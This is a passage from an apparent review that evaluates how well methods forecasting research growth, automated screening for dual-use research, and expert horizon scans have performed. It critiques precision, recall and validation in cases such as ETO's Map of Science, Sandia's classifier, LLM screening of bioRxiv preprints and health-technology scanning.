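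The index leaves out topics that the system correctly ignored, so a system can't score well by flagging nothing, as it can on overall accuracy. But the index still depends on the base rate. A system that flagged every topic would have no misses and would score the base rate. A score of 25% is therefore good if 4% of topics grow but poor if 20% do.

### Passing the test in six fields of nine

Klavans and colleagues tried to meet the FUSE standard across all of science. They divided tens of millions of papers into about 100,000 clusters and forecast which would have "exceptional growth" over the next three years, meaning that a cluster's share of all papers rises by more than 8% a year from its previous peak. Because the literature as a whole grows by about 2% a year, this corresponds to roughly 10% more papers each year. A cluster that starts at its peak needs about a third more papers after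 three years, much less than the tripling that Gracia requires.

They tested ten indicators and kept four: how long ago the cluster's share peaked, how recent its papers are, whether its authors have begun citing newer work, and how many of its papers appear in top journals. Paper recency has the largest weight. None of the four indicators measures links between clusters, so the forecast would not detect two fields merging unless one of them grew as a result.

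The results below are for forecasts made from 2014 data. The researchers used two sets of clusters, one built from papers up to 2012 and one from papers up to 2018. Each cell gives precision, then recall.

| Field | 2012 clusters | 2018 clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Applied physics | 46% / 68% | 45% / 67% |
| Computing | 43% / 65% | 48% / 73% |
| Biochemistry | 42% / 62% | 38% / 56% |
| Medicine | 35% / 51% | 40% / 59% |
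| Engineering | 34% / 50% | 37% / 56% |
| Basic physics | 36% / 50% | 24% / 35% |
| Infectious disease | 31% / 43% | 39% / 57% |
| Sustainability | 31% / 46% | 28% / 42% |
| Civics (such as law and economics) | 20% / 30% | 30% / 46% |

The first five of the nine fields meet the standard with both sets of clusters, and a different sixth field meets it with each set. Basic physics met it with only one set, because the forecast identified five of the ten clusters that grew.

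The forecasts worked particularly well in computing. About 5% of the 2012 computing clusters grew exceptionally, and a flagged cluster was about eight times as likely to do so as a random one. Eight of the ten highest-ranked clusters grew exceptionally, including those on software-defined networks and the internet of things. Of the other two, one grew by 4.4% a year and one shrank slightly.

To get these results, the researchers flagged 1.5 times as many clusters as actually grew, but a real forecaster wouldn't know in advance how many will grow. The 2018 clusters were also grouped partly using citations made after 2014, which wouldn't have been available for a 2014 forecast. The 2012 clusters don't have this second problem, so the first column is more trustworthy.

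The forecasts in the table also cover only clusters with at least 20 papers in the forecast year. When Klavans and colleagues included smaller ones, the overall index was below 25% in every year, with both sets of clusters. The cut-off was reasonable, because their users weren't interested in tiny clusters and a cluster with five papers needs only two more to count as growing exceptionally. But a new combination of threads is likely to start small, so the method works worst when a warning would come earliest.

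Much of the method's success comes from the tendency of growing topics to keep growing. Of the larger clusters whose share was at its peak in 2013, 18% went on to grow exceptionally, compared with fewer than 1% of those that had peaked three or more years earlier. So the forecast can identify which busy topics will stay busy, but it would probably miss a quiet topic that suddenly becomes important because another line of research has supplied a missing part.

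Klavans and colleagues also published ten forecasts for AI topics from 2018, including image captioning and few-shot learning, and said they would score them when data through 2021 became available. Gracia looked for the scores but did not find them. Klavans and colleagues suggest foresight or scenario analysis for fields where their method does badly.

### What happened when a forecast went into use

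The Map of Science is a rare case where a published test can be compared with a forecast in actual use. For its first growth model, Rahkovsky and colleagues adapted Klavans and colleagues' method to a larger collection of papers. In 2020 they expected 161 of the 600 large AI clusters to have extreme growth by May 2023, using the same 8% threshold.

The model performed worse than its tests had suggested. In ETO's *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science*, the Map's developers report that its precision was only about 10%, meaning that about one in ten of the clusters it flagged grew as fast as predicted. Slightly under 9% of all clusters in their data grow that fast. The two figures may not cover exactly the same clusters and years, but they suggest that a flagged cluster was only slightly more likely to grow that fast than one picked at random.

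It is unclear why the model did so much worse than the original. It used a different collection of papers and different clusters, and ETO notes that the pandemic disrupted publishing worldwide. The method had passed a careful test on past data but did badly on data from the following years. ETO deserves credit for publishing this result. Gracia surveyed public sources in September 2026 and found no commercial provider or public foresight programme that had published an evaluation of its own past lists.

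ETO has replaced the model with a neural network that uses 141 features of each cluster, such as its publication trends, document types, age and number of collaborating countries. The developers trained it on forecasts for 2015 to 2022, using data back to 2000. They repeated the growing clusters in the training data to stop the network from predicting no growth everywhere. They report "huge gains in predictive power" over the older type of model.

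Those gains come from a test on the 20% of clusters that the developers had kept out of training. These clusters cover the same years as the training clusters, so the test measures how well the network handles unfamiliar clusters but not how well it handles later years, when the first model's problems appeared. The network's predictions from data up to the end of 2025 cover 2026 to 2028, so they can't be fully tested until at least 2029.

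The new model is also harder to explain. The old one had only four parameters, so an analyst could see why it had flagged a cluster. FUSE's managers had found that users wanted forecasts they could understand, but ETO decided that the gain in accuracy was worth the loss in interpretability.

### Forecasting AI topics

Khanbayov and Kurban apply a much simpler method to AI conference papers. They found that major topics often stay marginal for years and then surge within one to three. Papers with "language model" among their keywords numbered fewer than 340 a year through 2022 and reached 3,720 in 2025. The researchers flag a topic if it meets four criteria:

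- It first reached three papers a year within the past three years.
- Its yearly count grew at least 2.5-fold in one of the two most recent years.
- It has appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
- It has between 5 and 300 papers a year.

They applied these criteria to 223 topics as of 2022. A topic counted as having "exploded" if its yearly number of papers at least tripled by 2025. The criteria flagged 71 topics, of which 19 exploded. Of the other 152, 11 exploded. These counts give a precision of 27%, a recall of 63% and a base rate of 13.5%.

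Khanbayov and Kurban don't report a critical success index, but their counts give 19 / (19 + 52 + 11), or about 23%. The method falls just short of the FUSE threshold because it has too many false alarms, although its recall is better than the required 50%. Its task was also easier in one respect, since 13.5% of its topics exploded, whereas about 5% of Klavans and colleagues' computing clusters grew exceptionally. Flagging all 223 topics would have given an index of 13.5%.

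Some of the false alarms were near misses, such as federated learning and causal inference, which both grew 2.5-fold. The topics the method missed are more worrying for studying convergence. They include interpretability, which grew 4.4-fold, and generative models, which grew 4.8-fold. Both failed the first criterion because they had been around too long. Old topics often become important when they are combined with new ones, as digital maps did in ride-hailing, and a rule that selects only new topics will miss them.

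The test may also slightly overstate the method's accuracy. Khanbayov and Kurban set the thresholds using earlier data, but they chose the criteria after examining five famous cases, including large language models and diffusion models, which surged after 2021. They acknowledge that one retrospective test in one field is no substitute for a forecast made in advance. When they applied the criteria to 2025, 126 topics met all four. If the precision stayed at 27%, about 34 of them would explode.

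### Sealed bets

Gracia's protocol is designed to prevent this kind of hindsight. Before anyone can know the outcome, the forecaster fixes the date of the forecast, the pool of candidates, the rule for judging them and the comparison with chance. The list always has 20 topics, so the forecaster can't keep lengthening it until it contains a success. The forecaster then computes a digital fingerprint of the list, which would change if even one topic changed, and records it with a public timestamp. The list stays secret until the verdict, when anyone can check that it matches the fingerprint. Gracia points out that this proves the list existed on a certain date but not that it is right.

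So far, the detector has only retrospective results. Of its 120 picks, 85 succeeded, while random picks from the same candidates would have averaged 26.7 successes. Only three picks, including COVID-19, shrank by 30% or more, compared with 15.1 expected by chance.

For comparison, Gracia ran some public methods on all the topics in the database. Burst detection, which looks for sudden increases in activity, found 45 strongly growing topics in 120 picks. Choosing the topics with the highest recent growth rates found only 22, and 47 of those picks shrank. A topic that has just grown rapidly is apparently quite likely to shrink afterward.

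The detector still beat chance when Gracia changed the definition of success. In nine variations, such as requiring topics to double or quadruple, it found between 2.5 and 5 times as many successes as chance would. Gracia also reports that, during development, a revised version seemed to do well because the test had mistakenly included data from later years. Without those data, its performance fell sharply.

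There are still good reasons for caution. Loxyn, the French company where Gracia works, owns the detector and keeps its design secret for commercial reasons. Outsiders don't know how it selects candidates or counts records, so they can't rebuild it or recount its results exactly. Gracia also knew the test's outcomes while developing the detector.

The sealed predictions should help to show whether the detector works. Gracia sealed six lists in September and October 2026, but only the last two use exactly the program that produced the 85 successes. Five of the lists, including one of those two, are due to be judged in early 2029, and the other in early 2030. If the detector is as good as the earlier results suggest, about 14 of the 20 topics on a list should succeed, compared with four or five by chance. Gracia has promised to publish the results even if the lists do no better than chance.

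Gracia also compared the detector with research funders, whose grants are another early sign of where a field is going. The US National Institutes of Health had awarded grants naming 56 of the detector's 63 distinct successful topics before the detector first listed them, typically almost five years earlier. But the 20 topics that appeared in the most grants each year did no better than random candidates. Funders support a very wide range of topics, so they fund many successful ones early without singling them out.

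### Growth is not harm

A correct growth forecast shows only that a topic attracted attention, not what people can do with the results or even whether the research succeeds. Gracia tested this on 125 drug molecules, 16 of which had failed. The detector could pick up researchers' growing interest in a molecule, but the early strength of the signal was no better than guessing at separating failures from survivors (an AUC of 0.496).

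A list of growing topics therefore consists mostly of popular ones. ETO currently forecasts extreme growth for about 5% of the Map's clusters, or roughly 4,600. Even if every forecast were correct, someone would still have to judge what each cluster could be used for, alone and combined with others, and the growth data would not help with that.

Some hazardous capabilities may not show up as growth. Klavans and colleagues ignore clusters with fewer than 20 papers a year, Khanbayov and Kurban tested only topics with at least ten, and Gracia's definition of success requires 100 records. Those limits make sense for finding important topics, but a few papers could supply the last missing part of a dangerous capability. Because papers come out some time after the work, the capability might also exist before the counts change. A growth forecast could be right about every topic on its list and still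 leave out a dangerous combination of topics that were each growing at an ordinary rate.

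## Have these methods been used to look for dangerous research?

A few researchers have published attempts to search the literature for dangerous research, mostly in biosecurity and export control. Nearly all of these attempts sort documents one at a time. The exception is the oldest, which combined two separate literatures.

### Swanson's list of viruses

Fifteen years after the fish-oil paper, Don Swanson applied literature-based discovery to biological weapons. In *Information discovery from complementary literatures*, Swanson, Smalheiser and Bookstein (2001) listed viruses that might have potential as weapons. They meant the list as a guide to the literature for people planning defences and public health measures.

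The researchers began with two sets of articles, each on a different aspect of viruses that matters for judging a possible weapon. Very few articles were in both sets. They downloaded the database records for each set and used a computer to extract every virus name that appeared in both.

This resembles the closed form of the A-B-C search, except that the shared terms were the result rather than a step towards it. A gardener could use the same method to find plants that survive drought and also feed bees, by collecting articles on each subject and listing the plants named in both. A computer would compare the articles, but the gardener would already have chosen which two properties to combine.

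Swanson and colleagues checked their list against an earlier, independently published list of the viruses that military experts considered the greatest threat. Their list included most of those viruses, far more than chance would explain. They inferred that the other viruses on their list shared important characteristics with the viruses on the earlier list.

The check is good evidence that the method can recover what experts already know, but much weaker evidence about the additional names, which were the reason for the search. Viruses that worry military experts have probably attracted a lot of research of every kind, so they would tend to appear in both literatures anyway. The overlap alone can't show how much of the result is due to the viruses' danger and how much to the amount of research on them.

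Ronald Kostoff, a text-mining specialist at the US Office of Naval Research, took the study seriously in *Predicting Biowarfare Agents Takes on Priority*, a magazine article written soon after the bioterrorist attacks of autumn 2001. He wrote that it had identified viruses with high potential as weapons, and argued that unrecognised agents pose a special threat because nobody would have prepared for them. His argument is a good reason to look for such agents, but it doesn't show that the study's list was right.

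Kostoff was later much more critical of the field. In *Literature-Related Discovery*, Kostoff, Block and colleagues (2007) reviewed open searches, which start from a problem without a solution in mind. They concluded that, until recently, most reported techniques had not produced any discoveries, although they thought newer ones could. They also questioned whether Swanson had been the first to link fish oil with Raynaud's disease. They argued that nobody can estimate the recall of such a method, because nobody knows how many discoveries there are to find, and that estimating its precision requires long testing of individual predictions.

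The virus study started from two chosen literatures, so the review's verdict on open searches doesn't apply directly. The problem with precision still applies, and it is worse here because nobody could responsibly run a trial on a virus like the one in which doctors tested fish oil on 32 patients. The new names on the list may therefore remain unconfirmed indefinitely, even if they are correct. The same would be true of any later list of this kind, such as the one that *Mining Candidate Viruses as Potential Bio-terrorism Weapons from Biomedical Literature* (2005) sought.

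### Sandia's classifier

Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States worked on the narrower problem of picking out the papers most in need of expert review for possible misuse. Journals relied on experts to notice such submissions, and a program that selected papers for them to review would save time. *Automated Recognition of Dual Use Publications* (Ting, Caswell and colleagues, 2019) used 272 biomedical abstracts with expert labels supplied by the University of Illinois. The original labels were "not DURC" (dual use research of concern), "potential DURC" and "DURC", but the researchers merged the last two.

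Their programs represented each abstract by the words it contained, giving more weight to words that were frequent in that abstract and rare in the others. This method ignores word order, so it represents "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" identically. The programs then learned which words distinguished the two groups. The researchers divided the abstracts into five parts, trained the programs on four and tested them on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part.

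The best programs detected about 90% of the abstracts labelled as at least potential DURC. Caswell, Ting and colleagues, in a poster also titled *Automated Recognition of Dual Use Publications*, at one point call this figure accuracy, but it is recall. Ting and colleagues deliberately favoured recall and accepted more false alarms. With some settings they got the false-positive rate below 30%, so fewer than 300 of every 1,000 harmless abstracts would still go to an expert. That would mean much less work for an editor who otherwise has to check all 1,000, but a flag would be a poor basis for accusing anyone of wrongdoing.

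A test on 272 abstracts can show that their wording contains some information about how these experts labelled them, but it can't measure the detection rate very precisely. If half of the abstracts were of concern, chance alone could shift a 90% detection rate by about five percentage points either way. The researchers also compared around 60 combinations of program, vocabulary and data reduction on the same abstracts, and the best of 60 results will usually look somewhat better than it would on new data.

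A bigger uncertainty is what the programs had learned. The keywords the experts had provided were not the strongest indicators, and the programs needed the other words to perform well. The context of a paper may reveal more about its potential for misuse than the obvious terms do. The collection may also have had some quirk that made the two groups easy to separate, as when all the cake recipes in a collection come from one magazine and all the bread recipes from another. Ting and colleagues wrote that more work was needed to explain why classification had been so easy, and to test whether the programs would perform as well on larger and more varied collections.

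Sandia has tried something similar for nuclear technology. In *Topic Modeling with Natural Language Processing*, Dunlavy, Bisila and colleagues (2020) used topic modelling, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, to look for publications relevant to nuclear proliferation. Analysts had been monitoring such publications with complex word searches defined by experts. The search was again for individual publications.

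### Screening a year or two of biology preprints

The largest published attempt to find DURC automatically is *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, May 2026). It used only the titles and abstracts of 52,713 papers that biologists had posted in 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, a server for preprints (papers made public before peer review).

A word filter based on official control lists and US policy kept 2,361 papers, or 4.5%. The researchers then had a language model, GPT-4.1, score each of the 1,000 most recent from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine criteria came from US policy on DURC, three from the related policy on pathogens that could cause pandemics, and five from the researchers themselves. The model scored every paper three times, with the criteria in a different order each time. The researchers flagged a paper if its average score on any criterion was at least 3.

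The model flagged 232 of the 1,000 papers it scored. Of these, 114 reached the threshold on a DURC criterion, 142 on a pandemic criterion and 53 on one of the researchers' own criteria, and 13 reached it in all three groups. If the filtered papers that the model didn't score were similar, the full total would be about 550, or 1% of all the preprints. This estimate is rough because the 1,000 papers were the newest, not a random sample.

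Sharma and colleagues also had two control sets scored, both of which they expected to contain little or nothing of concern. One consisted of 500 random bioRxiv papers that the word filter had rejected. The other consisted of 500 random papers from arXiv, a server used mainly for physics, mathematics and computer science. They also had a second model, gpt-oss-120b, score the 1,000 filtered papers. The average scores across all 17 criteria were:

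| Papers | Average score (0–5) |
|---|---|
| arXiv control set | 0.001 |
| bioRxiv papers rejected by the filter | 0.020 |
| Filtered bioRxiv papers, scored by gpt-oss-120b | 0.19 |
| Filtered bioRxiv papers, scored by GPT-4.1 | 1.16 |

The control sets show that the models don't give high scores at random and that they can distinguish papers containing the listed words from papers without them. This is reassuring, but the task is fairly easy. Distinguishing worrying papers from harmless ones on the same subjects would be a harder test, and the control sets don't include such papers. The researchers also report that all the scores differed significantly from random scoring with an average of 2.5, but only a nearly useless model would fail that test.

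The first control set also cannot show that the filter missed nothing, because it samples only 500 of the 50,352 rejected papers. Even if none of the 500 deserved a flag, about 300 of the others could still have deserved one, which is more than the study flagged.

The gap between the two models is more worrying, because GPT-4.1's average score for the same papers was about six times as high as the other model's. With the same threshold, the other model would presumably flag far fewer papers, so the figure of 232 depends heavily on the choice of model. The study offers no independent way to tell which model's scores are more accurate.

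The models' answers were also only moderately consistent across the three runs. The researchers measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The usual advice is to require at least 0.80 for reliable conclusions and 0.67 for tentative ones. GPT-4.1's alpha ranged from 0.33 to just under 0.80, depending on the criterion. Eight of the 17 criteria met the lower standard and none met the higher one. The two criteria with the lowest agreement were among the five that the researchers had devised themselves, which they acknowledge nobody has validated against an established policy.

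The second model's agreement values ranged from about 0.25 to 0.84. Sharma and colleagues count ten of its criteria as meeting the lower standard, but only five of the values they list do. Some criteria also have different names in that list than in the main results, so it is hard to tell which scores were consistent. These look like slips in what the researchers call ongoing work, but they make the reliability results hard to use.

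The flags could agree perfectly and still be wrong. To estimate precision, experts would have to read many of the flagged papers and judge which are DURC. To estimate recall, the researchers would need a set of papers already known to be DURC, which the study did not have. Sharma and colleagues state that the pipeline lacks large-scale human validation and that its scores are not definitive judgements of risk. They also note that abstracts omit much of the technical detail needed to judge risk, and that a flag does not indicate intent or the practical barriers to misuse.

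The study shows that a language model can narrow a large collection of abstracts to a shorter list, but not how many of the 232 papers were dangerous. A newer model might score more consistently, but it would not supply the missing expert judgements.

### The European Commission's monitor

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre and the University of Liège developed TIM Dual-use in 2020. TIM stands for "Tools for Innovation Monitoring", and "dual-use" is used in the export-control sense of anything with both civilian and military applications. This covers much more than DURC, including lasers, computers and aircraft parts. Researchers who share such technology abroad may need an export licence, and the tool helps find work that might require one.

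*The TIM Dual-use dashboard* (Sevini, Caponetti and colleagues, 2025) describes a database of more than 102 million scientific abstracts, patents and descriptions of EU-funded projects from 1996 onward. More than 380 keyword queries sort these documents by technology. Most queries correspond to items on the EU's control list, and others cover emerging technologies such as quantum computing and AI. The results include lists of documents, charts of yearly output, and networks showing which countries and organisations work together.

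The queries combine words with AND, OR and NOT. For example, a query on violin varnish might require "violin" AND "varnish". This would exclude most papers about painting furniture, but also a paper on violins that says "lacquer" instead. Each extra requirement tends to raise precision and lower recall. For emerging technologies, the developers chose broader queries because nobody yet knows all the possible applications.

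In 2021 the University of Liège and King's College London reviewed more than 400 queries for relevance and completeness. They added and removed keywords and merged some queries, which left 384. Sevini and colleagues, who describe this review, give no precision or recall figures. Their main conclusion is that a technical expert always has to assess the documents the tool finds, because a controlled item often differs from its civilian counterpart in a technical detail, such as the strength of a material, and titles and abstracts rarely mention such details.

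The Chaudfontaine Group's *Analyzing Strategic Trade Compliance Tools* (2023), an assessment by trade-control specialists from universities, industry and government, calls TIM Dual-use "a fairly valuable tool". The specialists judged it a reliable guide to what technology a given organisation could transfer. They noted that its sources are incomplete and that it doesn't cover transfers within companies or visits by foreign researchers. They based these opinions on trying the tool and did not count its right and wrong results. The assessment was not entirely independent, because the Liège unit that helped develop the tool also organised the group's meeting.

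According to the Joint Research Centre, users of the tool can map a country's research partnerships, check a university's past publications and monitor emerging technologies. Many countries also have to declare certain nuclear research to the International Atomic Energy Agency. *Supporting the Additional Protocol declarations on nuclear research and technology* (Sevini, Caponetti and colleagues, 2021) suggests that the tool could help governments find research groups they didn't know about, and help the agency check whether the declarations are complete. In these uses, the analyst already knows which technology matters and wants to find out who is working on it.

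### None of them tests for convergence

The Sandia classifier and the bioRxiv screening both look for single papers with worrying content, the first of the four possible targets for a detector. Like any item-by-item review, they would miss papers that are dangerous only in combination, no matter how accurate they became.

TIM Dual-use also retrieves individual documents, but its yearly charts can reveal a growing topic, the second target. It can show which scientific disciplines appear together in papers on a given technology, which goes part of the way towards detecting that fields are merging. But someone must first name the technology and write a query for it, so the tool can't be used to search for a combination that nobody has thought of.

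Swanson and colleagues came closest to the last two targets, since they joined literatures that had little contact. But they chose the two literatures because they already understood why the combination mattered. They then used a computer to find viruses that fitted the combination, and checked the results against the military experts' list. Neither step tested whether the method could have identified a dangerous combination if nobody had first chosen what to combine.

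There appears to be no published test of how well these methods detect research that becomes dangerous in combination. Such a test would need a set of confirmed cases to count hits and misses against, and no such set seems to be public. Sandia's 90% therefore can't be used as a measure of how well the methods detect such research, and neither can the scores for predicting new links or growing topics.

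Sharma and colleagues describe a chain in which technical information becomes public, AI helps less expert people understand it, and commercial laboratory services make it easier to act on. In their argument, the risk depends on these developments converging. Their pipeline addresses only the first step, and they say it does not validate the other two.

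## How often have expert horizon scans been right?

Unlike the programs described so far, expert panels can ask what several lines of research would make possible together. Governments and international bodies use horizon scanning widely. The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* draws on 129 exercises from 2020 to 2025. Far fewer published studies check scans against later events, and most come from health services.

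### How a structured scan works

Most structured scans derive from the Delphi technique, in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after learning what the others think. The aim is to pool the group's knowledge without letting senior or talkative people sway the rest, as they often do in meetings.

A typical version comes from Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, in *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, published in 2017. Their 27 participants, all based in Britain or the United States, looked for developments that were plausible, not yet widely known and likely to affect society. Each step guards against a particular kind of error:

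1. Each participant submitted two to five issues, after asking colleagues for ideas. This kept a few organisers from setting the agenda. The instructions asked for a middling level of detail, because a very broad issue contains many narrow ones and tends to score higher than any of them.
2. The organisers merged duplicates, removed the submitters' names from the remaining 70 issues and sent them to everyone. Nobody could then favour an issue because of who had proposed it.
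3. Participants privately scored each issue from 1 to 1,000 and noted whether they had heard of it before, which gave a check on novelty.
4. The organisers adjusted the scores for people's different habits. If one person gives three issues 600, 700 and 800, and another gives them 100, 200 and 300, they agree about everything except how generous to be. After the adjustment, both sets of scores become −1, 0 and 1.
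5. Participants could rescue issues that were about to drop out. This protects an idea that only a few people understand well enough to value. The shortlist had 34 issues.
6. Two or three participants investigated each issue on the shortlist. They were generally not experts on it and had not submitted it, so the discussion did not depend on enthusiasts alone.
7. The group discussed every issue at a workshop in Cambridge and then scored them again in private. The discussion spread information, and the private scoring let people change their minds, or refuse to, without pressure.

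After a few final adjustments, 20 issues remained. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* used the same basic procedure, known as IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), with 38 participants from 13 countries. The participants were not asked to reach a consensus.

Wintle and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi has a mixed record. Critics say it treats opinion as prediction and makes the results look more precise than they are. But some research has found that Delphi groups make better judgements than ordinary meetings, and IDEA did well against prediction markets in early studies. These findings are a reason to prefer a structured scan to an unstructured one, but they don't show that either can predict a new technology ten years ahead.

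A good procedure also can't make experts agree. Wintle and colleagues measured agreement in the first round with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and got 0.15, which is low. They call this substantial and note its high statistical significance, but significance only means that the agreement was unlikely to be zero. The median correlation between two participants' rankings was 0.11. Discussion may have brought them closer, but another panel of equally good experts could well have produced a different list. The 2020 list differed substantially from the 2017 one, although a broader definition of the field and three years of new research also contributed.

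### Britain's early warning system for health technology

Health services want to know about expensive drugs and devices before they arrive, and their records can be checked later. Simpson and colleagues (2004) evaluated Britain's early warning system as if it were a medical test. They compared its predictions with experts' opinions, made three to five years later, of each technology's impact.

The system had a recall of 71% and a specificity of 73%, but a precision of only 14%. Of the technologies it did not flag, 98% turned out to have little impact (the negative predictive value).

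Together these figures imply a base rate of about 6%, so a flagged technology was somewhat more than twice as likely to matter as one picked at random. The 98% is less impressive than it sounds, because about 94% of all the technologies had little impact.

The recall estimate was also based on few cases. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 36% to 92%, which suggests that fewer than ten technologies had turned out to matter, so one more miss would have lowered recall noticeably. Still, Simpson and colleagues considered the accuracy acceptable, and for a health service it may be, if a false alarm leads to little more than an unnecessary briefing.

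*Analyzing 10 years of early awareness and alert activity* (Packer, Fung and Stevens, 2012) compared the English scanning centre's work on drugs with databases kept by its users and by partners abroad. The centre had identified 92.5% of the technologies that later went through national appraisal, much higher than the earlier figure.

But noticing that a drug is on its way is easier than judging whether it will matter. The comparison is also partly circular. NICE, which appraises treatments for the health service in England, uses the centre's reports to help decide what to appraise (Doos, Ward and colleagues, 2016, *Accuracy of pharmaceutical company licensing predictions*). If NICE takes up a drug because the centre drew attention to it, the drug counts as a success for the centre.

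The same problem affects the false positives, which Packer and colleagues put at 60%. These are drugs the centre picked out that did not appear in the later records used for comparison. Some may have failed, but others may have been useful drugs that nobody appraised. The 60% seems to be the share of the centre's picks that were wrong. If so, although people call both of Simpson and colleagues' figures false-positive rates, the comparable one is 86%, the share of flags that were wrong, and not 27%, the share of unimportant technologies that the system flagged.

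A more recent study shows how much a score depends on what counts as success. Between April 2017 and October 2021, the centre's successor, the Innovation Observatory, notified NICE of 693 topics, each consisting of a medicine and a use for it. Khan, Gonzalez-Moral and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the loop between horizon scanning and health technology assessment*, looked up what had happened to them by November 2021:

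| Status in November 2021 | Topics |
|---|---|
| Guidance published | 70 |
| Appraisal in progress | 133 |
| Appraisal proposed | 149 |
| Still being scoped | 137 |
| Sent back for further monitoring | 27 |
| Suspended or terminated | 137 |
| Never prioritised | 40 |

NICE prioritised 94% of the Observatory's topics, but only 10% had led to published guidance. Among the 207 topics that had either led to guidance or stopped, 34% had led to guidance. This may be the fairest measure of how often the Observatory was right, but it will be too low if topics tend to stop sooner than they lead to guidance. None of these figures measures how many important medicines the Observatory missed, because Khan and colleagues started with the topics it had submitted.

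Many of the topics that stopped did so for reasons a scan could hardly have detected. The two most common reasons were that the company had withdrawn its licence application and that it had chosen not to send evidence to NICE, often after the Observatory had submitted the topic. Trial problems, including failed trials, were third.

Spain's RedETS programme scans for health technologies other than drugs and identified 338 of them between 2016 and 2023. In a preliminary evaluation of those from its main sources, 31% later received a full assessment report, and the programme had identified each of these technologies three years before its assessment. The other 69% were not necessarily mistakes, since assessors may pass over a worthwhile technology for lack of time or money. The 31% also doesn't measure recall, because it leaves out assessed technologies that the programme missed.

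### Known drugs and distant forecasts

Scanning for drugs is much easier than scanning for convergence. By the time a medicine reaches the Innovation Observatory's database, it has a name, an owner and usually some clinical trials. The Observatory searches trial registries, meets companies to discuss their plans, and uses a database that the companies fill in. About 85% of the topics that led to published guidance involved only medicines that already had a licence for another use.

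Even then, the timing is hard to predict. Doos, Ward and colleagues compared drug companies' forecasts of when they would receive a European licence with the actual dates. Only 24% of the forecasts were right to within a month. Of the 45 that the scanning centre received more than two years before licensing, nine were right and 30 were too early. Later forecasts were only slightly better, with 17 of 63 right. One month is a strict limit, and a health service could often plan around a larger error. But the companies were predicting the progress of their own products, which they knew far better than an outside panel could.

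There is less evidence on forecasts that look further ahead. Doos, Packer and colleagues, in *Past speculations of future health technologies*, collected 685 technologies from 15 forecasting studies published between 1986 and 2010. The predictions looked 11.6 years ahead on average, and included an effective HIV vaccine, artificial brain cells and an average lifespan of more than 100 years. Many of the predicted dates had passed when the collection appeared in 2017, but Doos and colleagues did not score the predictions, and wrote that the accuracy of the studies "remains to be researched".

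The 2020 bioengineering organisers cite one encouraging result, a review which found that a long-running Delphi study had been accurate on 14 of 18 developments in the health sector, a precision of 78%. That figure is hard to interpret without a base rate, because a panel can reach 78% by predicting things that most specialists already expect. It also leaves out any major developments that the panel failed to foresee.

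Scanners could make such checks easier by publishing more about what they did. In *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies* (2026), Garcia Gonzalez-Moral, Fairweather and colleagues proposed the first reporting checklist for scans of health technology. They tried it on 17 reports from the Innovation Observatory, where they work. Fewer than half described how the scanners had searched or how they had selected items. None stated how certain the evidence was or had a protocol registered in advance. Yet UK NSC's *Horizon scanning*, guidance from Britain's National Screening Committee, includes follow-up and evaluation among the standard steps of a scan.

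### Scans of bioengineering and dual-use research

The two bioengineering scans are more relevant to dangerous combinations, because their participants came from many fields and considered risks as well as benefits. Several issues on the 2017 list involved fields that were coming together, including laboratory automation in which AI software designs experiments for robots to carry out, the digital security of automated laboratories, and 3D printing of replacement organs. The 2020 list included protein design with machine learning, human genomics with cloud computing, and electronic probes that fuse with nerve cells.

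So expert panels can recognise convergence, at least once it has begun. But a scan's rules can make this harder. The 2020 organisers asked participants not to submit issues that covered multiple topics. "Technological convergence" was one of seven themes that came up in the workshop, but the group judged none of them precise enough to list. That was probably sensible, since nobody can act on a general warning that fields will merge. It also means a combination is listed only if a participant already has a specific one in mind. The organisers recommend including a broad range of technical expertise in future scans so that panels don't overlook the points where fields meet.

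*Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* also reports what had happened to some of the 2017 issues. Human genome editing had become front-page news when a Chinese researcher announced the birth of two gene-edited girls (in 2018; the paper incorrectly gives 2019). Researchers had improved photosynthesis in plants, increasing their biomass in the field by about 20%, and several COVID-19 vaccine candidates used platforms first developed for other diseases. Military funding for bioengineering remained substantial.

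This update is informative, but it doesn't measure the scan's overall accuracy because it covers only four of the 20 issues, and all four had made progress or remained important. The organisers suggest pairing future scans with systematic reviews of their accuracy.

A review of the scans' accuracy would first have to decide what they had predicted. Participants rated each issue's suitability for the list, which combined plausibility, novelty and impact. They did not estimate the probability that something would happen by a certain date. An issue such as "Human genome editing" names only a subject, so it is hard to say what would have made it wrong. Wintle and colleagues sorted the issues by when they would be most relevant, but describe relevance as "a subjective and fuzzy measure".

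The 2020 panel expected protein design to be most relevant within five years, and machine learning did transform the field in that time. This looks like a success, although the scan cited 2019 papers that had already made substantial progress. The panel recognised a strong trend early enough to be useful, which is easier than foreseeing a combination before anyone has tried it. In 2026, other panels scanned the overlap between AI and biology directly.

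In 2021, the World Health Organization published a horizon scan of dual-use concerns. According to CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies extreme risks, an international group of experts examined developments that could cause concern over the next two decades and identified 15 priorities. At least two are about governance, including the lack of a global framework for dual-use research of concern. That framework was already missing when the scan was published, so its absence can't be scored as a forecast. The scan's period runs until about 2041, and any score before then would cover only part of it.

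### The mirror-life warning

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* about mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things. No such organism existed. The scientists argued that mirror bacteria might escape many of the natural defences of people, animals and plants, and might cause severe and lasting harm. They recommended that nobody create them unless strong evidence showed that they would be safe.

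The warning about mirror bacteria is probably the clearest public example of experts seeing a dangerous convergence in advance. Creating such bacteria would take major advances in more than one field, and the group that gave the warning thought this was at least a decade away. Much of the relevant research had harmless aims, such as longer-lasting medicines. Judging the danger also required knowledge of immunology, ecology and other subjects outside the fields that might make the bacteria possible. Some of the scientists had once hoped to create mirror life themselves and changed their minds after considering the risks.

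The warning came from a group of specialists who examined one possibility in depth and published a long technical report on it, not from a horizon scan of the kind described above, which discusses dozens of issues briefly. In 2025 researchers met in Paris and Manchester to discuss the risks. Much of the debate was about where to set limits on research, because many scientists want to continue useful work on mirror-image molecules that falls well short of making an organism.

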